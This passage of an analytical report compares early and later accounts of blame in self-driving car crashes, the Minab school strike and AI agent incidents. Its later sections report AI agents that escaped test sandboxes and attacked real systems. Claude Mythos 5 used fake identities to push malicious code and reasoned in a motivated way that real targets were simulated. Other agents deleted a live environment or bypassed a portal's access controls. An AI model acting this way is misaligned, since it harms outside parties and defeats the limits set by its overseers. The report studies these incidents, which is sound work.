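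The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It said three failings by Uber contributed: poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, and too little action against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

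By the definitions used here, this case is a redistribution of blame, though people often describe it as a reversal. Moir blamed Herzberg, and the NTSB still included her but added the operator, Uber and the state. The NTSB rejected Moir's claim that a driver could hardly have avoided the crash, and the suggestion that Uber had no part in it.

The criminal case was narrower than the NTSB's account. A county prosecutor decided in March 2019 not to charge Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, as *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to TTNews' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*. The operator was therefore the only person convicted, as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict. The idea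 only partly fits her, though, because the NTSB named her own failure as the probable cause.

Moir later said she regretted how her statements had become part of the story, according to Phoenix New Times' *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash*.

### Inattentive drivers and permissive design

In both cases below, the driver was not watching the road and so was an obvious culprit from the start. The later dispute was over whether the car's design had made it too easy to stop watching.

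On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a truck turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. Tesla announced the death in a blog post on 30 June, nearly eight weeks later, and said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. This first statement was unusually slow, and Tesla had the car's data to draw on. Tesla was fairly candid about Autopilot's failure to detect the truck, but it presented the failure as the result of rare circumstances and reminded readers that drivers had to stay alert.

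NHTSA closed its own investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. It reasoned that emergency braking systems of that period were designed to prevent rear-end collisions, not collisions with vehicles crossing ahead. It also estimated that the driver should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds before the crash.

In September 2017, the NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed to that overreliance by letting the driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla's own guidance warned against. Autopilot monitored attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. It stayed on even though it detected the driver's hands for only 25 seconds of the roughly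 37 minutes it was in use on the trip.

The agencies reached different conclusions because they were answering different questions. NHTSA was deciding whether the car had a defect that justified a recall, and a car that performs as its maker intended can pass that test. The NTSB was looking for the causes of the crash, which can include a design that works exactly as intended. Quoting only NHTSA's finding gives the impression that the official verdict cleared Tesla. The NTSB's finding redistributed the blame in Tesla's first statement, keeping the driver's inattention as part of the cause and adding the car's design.

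A jury reached a similar conclusion about the second crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it, and Benavides died. McGee blamed himself at the scene, telling police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. His admission was very strong evidence against him, and for years there was little reason to look further.

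Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. In August 2025 a Miami jury found the company 33% responsible, leaving most of the responsibility with McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it.

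Part of that evidence came from data the car had recorded around the crash, which Tesla had said it could not find. An expert working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer, The Washington Post reported in August 2025. Tesla denied hiding it. Whatever the reason it was missing, the first account stood for years partly because the best evidence for testing it was unavailable.

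Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On 9 July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, filed a brief urging the court to throw out the verdict. The Chamber argues that the verdict would impose a duty on carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief the same day, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They asked the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial, and failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

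For now, the outcome is a redistribution of legal liability only. Jurors decide a legal claim on the evidence that two opposing sides choose to present, whereas the NTSB investigates cause. If Tesla wins outright on appeal, McGee's first account will be the only one that remains.

### Spring, 2021

On 17 April 2021 a Tesla Model S left the road in Spring, a suburb of Houston, hit a tree and caught fire. Both men inside died. Constable Mark Herman, who led a local police force, soon told reporters that his investigators were "100% certain" that nobody had been in the driver's seat.

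Their evidence was the position of the bodies, with one man in the front passenger seat and the other in the back, as Autobody News' *Fatal 2021 TX Tesla Crash Tied to Excessive Speed, Not Autopilot* explains. Several news outlets promptly called the crash "driverless". Herman was more cautious with The Wall Street Journal, saying the preliminary investigation was "not complete yet", according to the Dallas Express. InsideEVs later wrote that many reports at the time blamed Tesla and Autopilot.

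Two days after the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the data recovered so far showed Autopilot had not been on. His statement doesn't count as an early blame verdict because it ruled out one cause without naming another, but it held up better than the constable's statement.

The NTSB disproved the driverless theory in stages. Its preliminary report of 10 May 2021 described tests with a similar car on the same road (NTSB, 2021). Autopilot needs both speed control and automated steering, but only the speed control would switch on there. The owner's home security cameras had also filmed the owner getting into the driver's seat, according to Claims Journal's *Automated Steering ‘Not Available’ on Texas Road Where Tesla Crashed* (2021). This evidence made the theory doubtful 23 days after the crash, although the owner could still have changed seats on the way.

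In October 2021 the NTSB (2021) concluded from the damage to the steering wheel and the car's data recorder that both the driver's and the passenger's seats had been occupied at the moment of the crash. Its final report, released in February 2023, attributed the crash to excessive speed and alcohol. The driver had apparently hit the front airbag and then moved to the back seat, according to Fortune (2023).

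The first verdict on the Spring crash was completely reversed. The police were right about where the bodies were, but that showed only where the men had ended up. The first section suggested that a verdict is most vulnerable to reversal when it places someone at the scene who was never there. The Spring verdict made the opposite error by leaving out someone who was there.

In covering the correction, The Dallas Express wrongly wrote that the NTSB's report had "cleared" Tesla "of liability", which the NTSB has no power to do.

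### Drivers who blame the software

In July 2017 a Tesla overturned in a marsh in Minnesota. The driver told sheriff's deputies that the car had suddenly accelerated when he switched on Autopilot, and the story was in the news within days. He then wrote to the sheriff's office that he had been confused after the crash. After talking to his passengers, he now remembered pressing the accelerator, which had disengaged Autopilot before the car left the road.

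No federal investigation followed, so strictly speaking the original verdict is untested. A retraction is good evidence that the first statement was wrong, especially when it goes against the speaker's interest, but it relies on the same person's memory as the first statement did.

A fatal crash in Katy, Texas, raised the same issue nine years later. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street and into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told the sheriff's office that he had been using the car's automated driving feature. Four days later, Fortune ran Condon's article under a headline saying that "a Tesla on autopilot" had killed her at home. In the article, Condon wrote that it was unclear what role the technology had played, if any.

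Tesla gave the opposite verdict almost immediately. The head of its self-driving programme said the driver had overridden the automation by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*. Tesla had data from the car, so its evidence was far better than the headline writer's. Avila's family sued both Tesla and the driver on 23 June, claiming the company was at least partly responsible, ABC13 Houston's *Crash victim's family files lawsuit against Tesla, driver* (2026) reported. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July.

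The NTSB published its preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), on 15 July. It found that the driver had engaged FSD and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026) pointed out that these findings support Tesla's account.

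They are also compatible with what the driver told police. He had FSD switched on, and his foot was controlling the speed. A driver in that position may believe that the car is doing the driving, so "I was using self-driving" can be true and still mislead people. The headline wrongly equated FSD being switched on with FSD driving the car into the house.

Covering Katy News said the NTSB had independently confirmed Tesla's statement. That is partly fair, since the NTSB did its own work and had security camera footage of the car's path, but in both accounts the crucial fact about the pedal comes from data recorded by the Tesla. The preliminary report doesn't explain why the driver pressed the accelerator or address whether the car should have allowed that speed on that street, a question similar to the one about permissive design that the NTSB asked after Williston. In July 2026, the NTSB said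 all aspects of the crash were still under investigation.

Tesla and the sheriff's office are both parties to that investigation. The NTSB removed Tesla from its earlier investigation of a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, after the company made public statements about it.

### Cruise, August and October 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was probably wrongly blamed in one early verdict, and less than two months later it certainly issued a bad verdict itself.

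On 14 August 2023, San Francisco firefighters wrote in incident reports that two stationary Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a badly injured pedestrian, who later died. The reports reached the press in early September. Cruise responded with footage from its cars and said that one car had driven away promptly and that the ambulance had room to pass the other.

If Cruise described the footage accurately, the firefighters' claim was wrong or greatly exaggerated. But no regulator appears to have published a finding on the delay, and the evidence that clears Cruise comes from the company itself. It is safest to classify the claim as untested, though the available evidence favours Cruise.

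On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. Cruise told the press the next day that a human-driven car had struck her first and that its own car had braked hard to reduce the impact. Both statements were true, but Cruise did not mention that the robotaxi had then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. Staff knew about the dragging by the morning of 3 October, but the video Cruise showed reporters stopped before that point.

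California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented information about the safety of its cars. Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report, published in January 2024, found that Cruise had meant to inform regulators by showing them the full video, but that poor internet connections had interfered with some of the showings and staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The report blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive.

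A technical review by the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, which led it to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000.

The human driver remained responsible for the first impact, so this is another redistribution of blame. It is also a reason to be careful with the August footage, since genuine video can still mislead when the company chooses where it stops.

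### Waymo in Santa Monica, 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported the collision to NHTSA the same day and published its account five days later.

According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and that its car had performed as planned. Police said that, according to preliminary information, she had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. Goddard, Ralph and colleagues warned reporters about this kind of detail.

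Waymo said its system "immediately detected" the child and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, according to The Star's *Waymo probed after robotaxi struck child near California school* (2026). The company added that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report published on 3 March, supports much of this. The car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, and the girl crossed quickly from between two vehicles. The report doesn't give a speed at impact, so it doesn't confirm Waymo's figure of under 6 mph.

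One detail changed in the NTSB's account, which described a queue of five vehicles waiting at a stop sign rather than a double-parked SUV. The girl got out of the last vehicle and crossed in front of it, behind a Chevrolet Suburban. This matters because a double-parked SUV suggests that another driver broke the rules and created the danger, whereas a queue outside a school at drop-off time is normal, and a careful driver might expect a child to step out of it.

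The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. At 17 mph a car covers 40 feet in less than two seconds, so the robotaxi had only just left the school zone. The preliminary report doesn't give the robotaxi's speed there.

In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, William Riggs of the University of San Francisco gave an early opinion that Waymo's cars keep to speed limits, unlike many humans in school zones, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. That is probably true, but he compares the robotaxi with a speeding human, and Waymo's model compares it with a human already driving at 17 mph when the child appears. Neither comparison covers a driver who sees the queue and slows down before the child appears.

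NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car had been cautious enough. The NHTSA (2026) notice lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. So there probably were double-parked vehicles on the street, even if the girl didn't emerge from behind one.

The NTSB had not issued a probable cause by September 2026, so it had neither confirmed nor contradicted Waymo's account of who was to blame. If the NTSB accepts in its final report that the crossing was sudden but faults the car's speed near the queue, some of the blame would shift to the car.

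### Counting the errors

The table below lists one early verdict from each case. For Katy, that verdict is the headline, because it came from outside the company and reached a national audience.

| Case | First verdict | How soon | Later finding | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Williston, 2016 | Tesla: driver and Autopilot both missed a white trailer in rare conditions | 8 weeks | NTSB, September 2017: both drivers, with Autopilot's permissive design contributing | Redistribution | Favoured the company |
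| Tesla, Minnesota, 2017 | Driver: Autopilot accelerated suddenly | Days | Driver withdrew the claim the same month | Untested | Probably blamed the machine wrongly |
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Police chief: pedestrian stepped out, Uber likely not at fault | 1 day | NTSB, November 2019: distracted operator, with Uber, the pedestrian and the state contributing | Redistribution | Favoured the company |
| Tesla, Key Largo, 2019 | Driver: he looked down for his phone | Same day | Jury, August 2025: Tesla 33% responsible; appeal pending | Redistribution of liability, for now | Favoured the company, if the verdict stands |
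| Tesla, Spring, 2021 | Constable: nobody was in the driver's seat | Days | NTSB, February 2023: driver was in the seat; speed and alcohol | Reversal | Blamed the machine wrongly |
| Cruise, August 2023 | Firefighters: robotaxis delayed an ambulance | Public after 3 weeks | No formal finding; Cruise's video disputes the claim | Untested | Probably blamed the machine wrongly |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Cruise: human driver hit the pedestrian, robotaxi braked | 1 day | Regulators and outside reviewers, 2023–24: robotaxi also dragged her | Redistribution | Favoured the company |
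| Waymo, Santa Monica, 2026 | Waymo: child ran out suddenly | 5 days | NTSB preliminary report, March 2026; no cause yet | Untested so far | Unknown |
| Tesla, Katy, 2026 | Headline: a Tesla "on autopilot" killed a woman | 4 days | NTSB preliminary report, July 2026: driver overrode FSD; no cause yet | Untested so far | Probably blamed the machine wrongly |

Four first verdicts erred in the company's favour and four wrongly blamed the machine, while Waymo's is undecided. These totals are equal only if weak evidence counts the same as strong evidence. Of the four verdicts that wrongly blamed the machine, only Spring's was contradicted by a completed investigation. The evidence against the other three is a retraction, a company's own video and a preliminary report. If only completed official findings count, and the Key Largo verdict is set aside until the appeal is decided, three first verdicts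 erred in the company's favour and one erred against it.

The verdicts that favoured companies mostly erred by leaving something out, such as the permissive design at Williston or the dragging in San Francisco. Those that blamed the machine tended to get a basic fact wrong about who or what was in control. This difference would explain why the first group led to redistributions of blame and the only reversal came from the second. It also suggests that car data will correct the second kind of error faster, because a recorder can show that a foot was on the pedal but not that a company had a poor safety culture.

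These nine cases can't be used to estimate how often first accounts are reversed. They are well known because somebody contested the first account, or because the account changed in a way that made news. Correct first accounts, such as a police officer rightly blaming a drunk driver, rarely get articles, which is probably why the table contains no confirmations. The count also depends on whose statement is used as the first account. If the Katy row used Tesla's statement instead of the headline, it would probably become a confirmation.

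Estimating how often early blame verdicts are overturned would require a list of crashes that weren't chosen for their controversy. NHTSA's 46 special investigations of Teslas would be a reasonable start, since the agency opened them before the findings were known. Someone would have to find the first public statement about each crash and compare it with the final finding. The result would apply only to Tesla crashes serious or unusual enough to prompt a federal investigation.

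## AI agent and military incidents: competing accounts of cause

After a road crash, police and sometimes the NTSB collect evidence that the company involved doesn't fully control. When an AI agent breaks into the wrong computer or a missile hits the wrong building, the organisation that ran the operation usually holds most of the evidence. In the cases below, the early verdicts came from companies, politicians, unnamed sources and commentators, and none has yet led to a report comparable to the NTSB's.

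### Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first morning of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, according to a reconstruction the Associated Press published in July. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base and stood in the same walled compound.

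Critics soon blamed AI for the school strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) traces this to reports that the US military had used Anthropic's model Claude in capturing Venezuela's president, and to a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The suspicion also had some basis in the military's use of AI during the campaign. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* reported that US forces were running the campaign with Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, which is partly powered by Claude. Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

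| Date in 2026 | Claim | Who made it | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 28 February | The United States hit the school | Iran's government | The site and the wreckage, but no US targeting records |
| Early March | AI was to blame | Critics and commentators | Press reports that the US military used Claude |
| 9 March | Iran may have fired the missile itself | President Trump | US military records, in principle, but he cited no evidence |
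| 11 March | The US was at fault, probably because of an intelligence error | Unnamed officials, speaking to several news outlets | A preliminary military investigation |
| 18 March | Human analysts were to blame, not AI | Former officials and unnamed sources, speaking to Albergotti | Partial knowledge of the campaign and of how the US normally picks targets |
| By early July | "I don't think it was us" | President Trump | He said he had not read the Pentagon's report |
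| Early July | One analyst had identified the school up to seven years earlier, but the people who develop targets did not know | An unnamed US official, speaking to AP | Knowledge of the investigation |

The finding of 11 March reached the public only through leaks. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) attributed it to an official who was not authorised to speak. The next day, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) referred to "reported findings" in its text but to "findings" in its headline.

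Albergotti's headline is also more definite than the article's evidence supports. Much of the article describes how the US military normally handles a fixed target. Analysts put it on a list long in advance, military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers look at the target again a day or two before the strike. If that happened at Minab, the school probably got onto the list without Claude's help. A former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. However, the military added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and another of the Post's sources did not know whether the school was one of them.

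Even if the entry was old, AI could still have played a part. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may have missed an updated check because the campaign was so fast and large, and Maven was one reason for the speed. Under the European railway rules, the outdated record would be a causal factor and the faster planning could be a contributing factor. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Both arguments may be right, because the military could have used AI to plan strikes faster without using it to check old targets.

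The Pentagon had not published its investigation into the Iran school strike by July. The television station KEYT reported that investigators sent their findings in April to US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. An official said the delay was because the failures went back years and needed more examination. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that a related review of the intelligence was also late. In a letter of 13 July, lawmakers requested the complete, unredacted investigation (U.S. Senate, 2026), as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported the same day in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. AP noted that in 2021 the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

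PressTV, an Iranian state broadcaster, published *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* in September 2026. It too attributed its account to officials involved in the investigation, so it adds to the reported findings but does not make them official.

The verdict against Claude is therefore untested. The reported findings make it unlikely that Claude was the main cause, but neither the Post nor AP reported any finding about the AI tools' role.

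### Two database entries on the school

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor has an AI-generated entry on the strike, *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*. According to its summary, a US military AI system, "reportedly Claude, caused a fatal targeting error". The most recent article attached to the entry dates from 19 March, eight days after officials began to blame outdated intelligence. The summary also mentions "outdated data and maps", so it includes the newer explanation but keeps Claude as the reported cause.

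The rest of the entry contradicts the summary. It lists physical death as the type of harm but classifies the event as a "hazard", the monitor's term for something that could lead to harm but hasn't yet. The stated reason is that "the article does not report any realized injury". That makes sense only if the software was assessing another article, and most of the six attached to the entry are about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon or AI companies' policies on weapons. The monitor's notes describe only one, an Italian opinion piece, as connecting Claude to the deaths. The OECD also warns readers not to present the entry as its official view, so writing that "the OECD found that Claude caused the strike" would wrongly attribute the entry's view to the OECD and treat a contradictory account as a finding.

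The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* is worded more carefully. Its title contains both "purportedly" and "reportedly", and its description mentions the possible use of outdated target data. But an automated classifier labeled the main cause of the risk as "AI". The entry cites only two articles, the Post's and a Guardian article whose headline says AI got the blame but the truth is "far more worrying".

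A researcher who relied on the downloaded classifications to count causes would record Minab as an AI failure in both collections, though one who read the articles probably wouldn't.

### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system, and that the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment.

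Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

The two sides disagree about the second event but seem to agree on how the first one happened. An engineer used an AI agent with wider permissions than it should have had, and the agent's changes took a service down. Amazon acknowledged that AI was involved when it told the Financial Times that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved".

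Amazon mainly argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. That is a good reason to expect similar outages without AI, but it doesn't rule out AI as a cause of this one. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but might well have looked at it and decided not to. By the test in the railway rules, the permissions and the agent's decision are both causal factors, because the outage would probably not have happened if either had been absent. The Financial Times's sources emphasised the decision, and Amazon emphasised the permissions.

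The word "user" is also misleading here. In the pharmacy example, the developer was blaming a customer. At AWS, the user was an Amazon engineer using Kiro, an Amazon product, on an Amazon service, so Amazon would be responsible whether the engineer or the tool was at fault. Calling it "user error" does, however, protect the reputation of Kiro, which Amazon sells to other companies.

Afterwards, Amazon required a second person's review for access to live systems. This would guard against mistakes by either an engineer or an agent, so it doesn't settle the dispute over the cause. Amazon reviews its incidents through an internal process called Correction of Error, but it published only its conclusion. The Financial Times's sources were anonymous, and no outside investigator has published an examination of the records, so both verdicts are untested.

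### Anthropic's first verdict on its own tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar events and reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the models connected to the internet.

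Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and settings around a model, and an alignment failure means the model itself didn't behave as its developers intended. Anthropic said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. It contrasted the incidents with OpenAI's, in which the models had forced their way out.

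A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still gave the misconfiguration as the reason the models had reached the internet. In September Anthropic largely withdrew its first verdict, saying it "should have avoided making such strong claims" based on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

Anthropic changed its mind after running experiments. It restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, from points partway through the exercise and edited the evidence in front of it. When the evidence pointed more clearly to the real internet, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual results from the exercise, without the surrounding context, to separate copies of the model, which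 were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way that justified carrying on, and had been reckless.

The experiments also undermined the tentative suggestion in the July account that newer models behave better. Anthropic had based this on one unreleased research model, which stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. In most of the reruns, the same model kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

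In substance, Anthropic has redistributed the blame. It still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet, but it now puts part of the blame on its models. Strictly speaking, the verdict is untested, because Anthropic both issued and revised it. The revision is more credible than the original, however, because Anthropic was speaking against its own interest, like the Minnesota driver who withdrew his claim about Autopilot. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate with wide access to its records and staff.

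Anthropic had the complete records and full access to the models in July, so lack of evidence doesn't explain its mistake. It had spent a week on the review, wanted to disclose quickly, and accepted the models' own account of their reasoning. An AI agent's excuses warrant the same caution as the confessions discussed in the first section.

OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry dated 1 September, attributes the incidents to "misconfigured test environments". That was a fair summary of what Anthropic had said in July, but the entry predates the September revision.

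### The UK AI Security Institute's test

On 28 July 2026, two days before Anthropic's first post, the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual traffic leaving one of its security exercises. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

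Its first explanation had four parts:

- The agent pursued its goal persistently.
- The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions made it look impossible without going out of bounds.
- The institute had deliberately left the internet open, and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.
- Nobody had told the agent not to use the internet in this way or deceive people.

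Three of the four are at least partly about the institute's own choices. The institute also noted that the faulty instructions could not fully explain the misbehavior, since agents misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. It said the evidence was mixed on whether the agent had known it was dealing with real people, and gave no verdict.

Others reacted quickly. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies", which puts the blame on the testers. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) included a statement from Anthropic calling for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely. The statement directs attention to the test and away from the model without giving a verdict.

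On 23 October the institute and Anthropic published separate analyses. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) presents the model's alignment as part of the explanation, alongside the security failings the institute had already reported. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

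*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's full technical report, tests the question the institute had left open in August. The researchers took the summary of earlier work that the model had been relying on and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation cut off from the outside world or asked it directly about the situation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But in the simulation it continued the attack in every sample they observed, even with all 16 additions.

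Next they added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues find this worrying, and it is, but the model stopped in the other 22. The lack of an explicit prohibition, the last item on the institute's August list, therefore seems to have mattered a great deal. The comparison is imperfect because an instruction would normally come from the user or the system's settings, not from a summary of earlier work.

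The researchers also asked several models whether the maintainer was real, and sorted the bad arguments in their answers into 15 types. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes argued that the environment must be fake because its clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. It made more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so the researchers doubt that they were ordinary mistakes. They call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but say their evidence about training is indirect.

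The researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, and the results made it harder to blame the test alone. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an out-of-bounds target in 60% of its runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% for Claude Opus 5. If the set-up fully explained the behaviour, these rates should have been much closer. But GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its rate is hard to interpret.

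Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about why. One explanation is better training. The other is that the newer models more often suspect an alignment test and behave accordingly. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently separate the two. This affects the verdict on Mythos 5, because if the newer models are only better at spotting tests, the fault may not be unique to Mythos 5.

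The October analyses shift some of the blame to the model by adding its reasoning to a list of causes that mostly concerned the test. The institute, which ran the test, benefits if attention moves to the model, while Anthropic, which built the model, benefits if attention stays on the test. Their agreement that Mythos 5 reasoned badly is therefore more convincing than either analysis would be alone, though they shared transcripts and discussed their findings while they worked. The institute has given METR the transcripts for an independent review.

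The August report has held up better than Anthropic's July post, although the institute published it only a week after discovering the incident. The institute listed several conditions, said that the faulty instructions could not fully explain the incident, and withheld a verdict on what the model had believed. A withheld verdict can't be overturned, and it leaves the question open for further investigation. The drawback is that people who have no other cause to consider may keep relying on the first one they heard, as in Johnson and Seifert's warehouse experiment.

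### The Medicare portal breach

On 24 September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a public website for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent had reached both public and non-public files. Albanese said "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

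The early reports give different dates for the breach, June in Coker's and 18 July in AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Coker's headline attributes the breach to the agent, while AsiaOne's attributes it to the company.

Albanese said an OpenAI agent had breached the Medicare portal, but that doesn't explain why the breach happened. OpenAI had the agent's records and the Australian government had the website's, so neither could give a full account alone. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that the agent bypassed the site's access controls and that Albanese ordered a forensic investigation. A full explanation would need to cover what the agent was trying to do, why nobody at OpenAI stopped it, and how a public website gave access to non-public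 files. Until an investigation reports on these questions, his verdict is untested, even if nobody disputes that the agent was OpenAI's.

Much of the argument was about how long disclosure took, rather than what caused the breach. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later described emails and text messages that showed delays in Canberra too, so blame for the delay may also need to be redistributed.

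By then OpenAI was regularly publishing accounts of its agents' misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues list notices on three incidents and nine further reports by September. They also cite an outside investigation by METR and the research group Redwood Research, published in August, of the Hugging Face incident.

### Where the blame goes

Besides the model, the user and the permissions, a fourth explanation for an incident is a rogue employee. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the chatbot's instructions, meaning that someone inside the company had broken the rules. It then announced extra checks to prevent employees from changing those instructions without review. If one person could previously change them without anyone else's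 approval, the missing check was also a cause.

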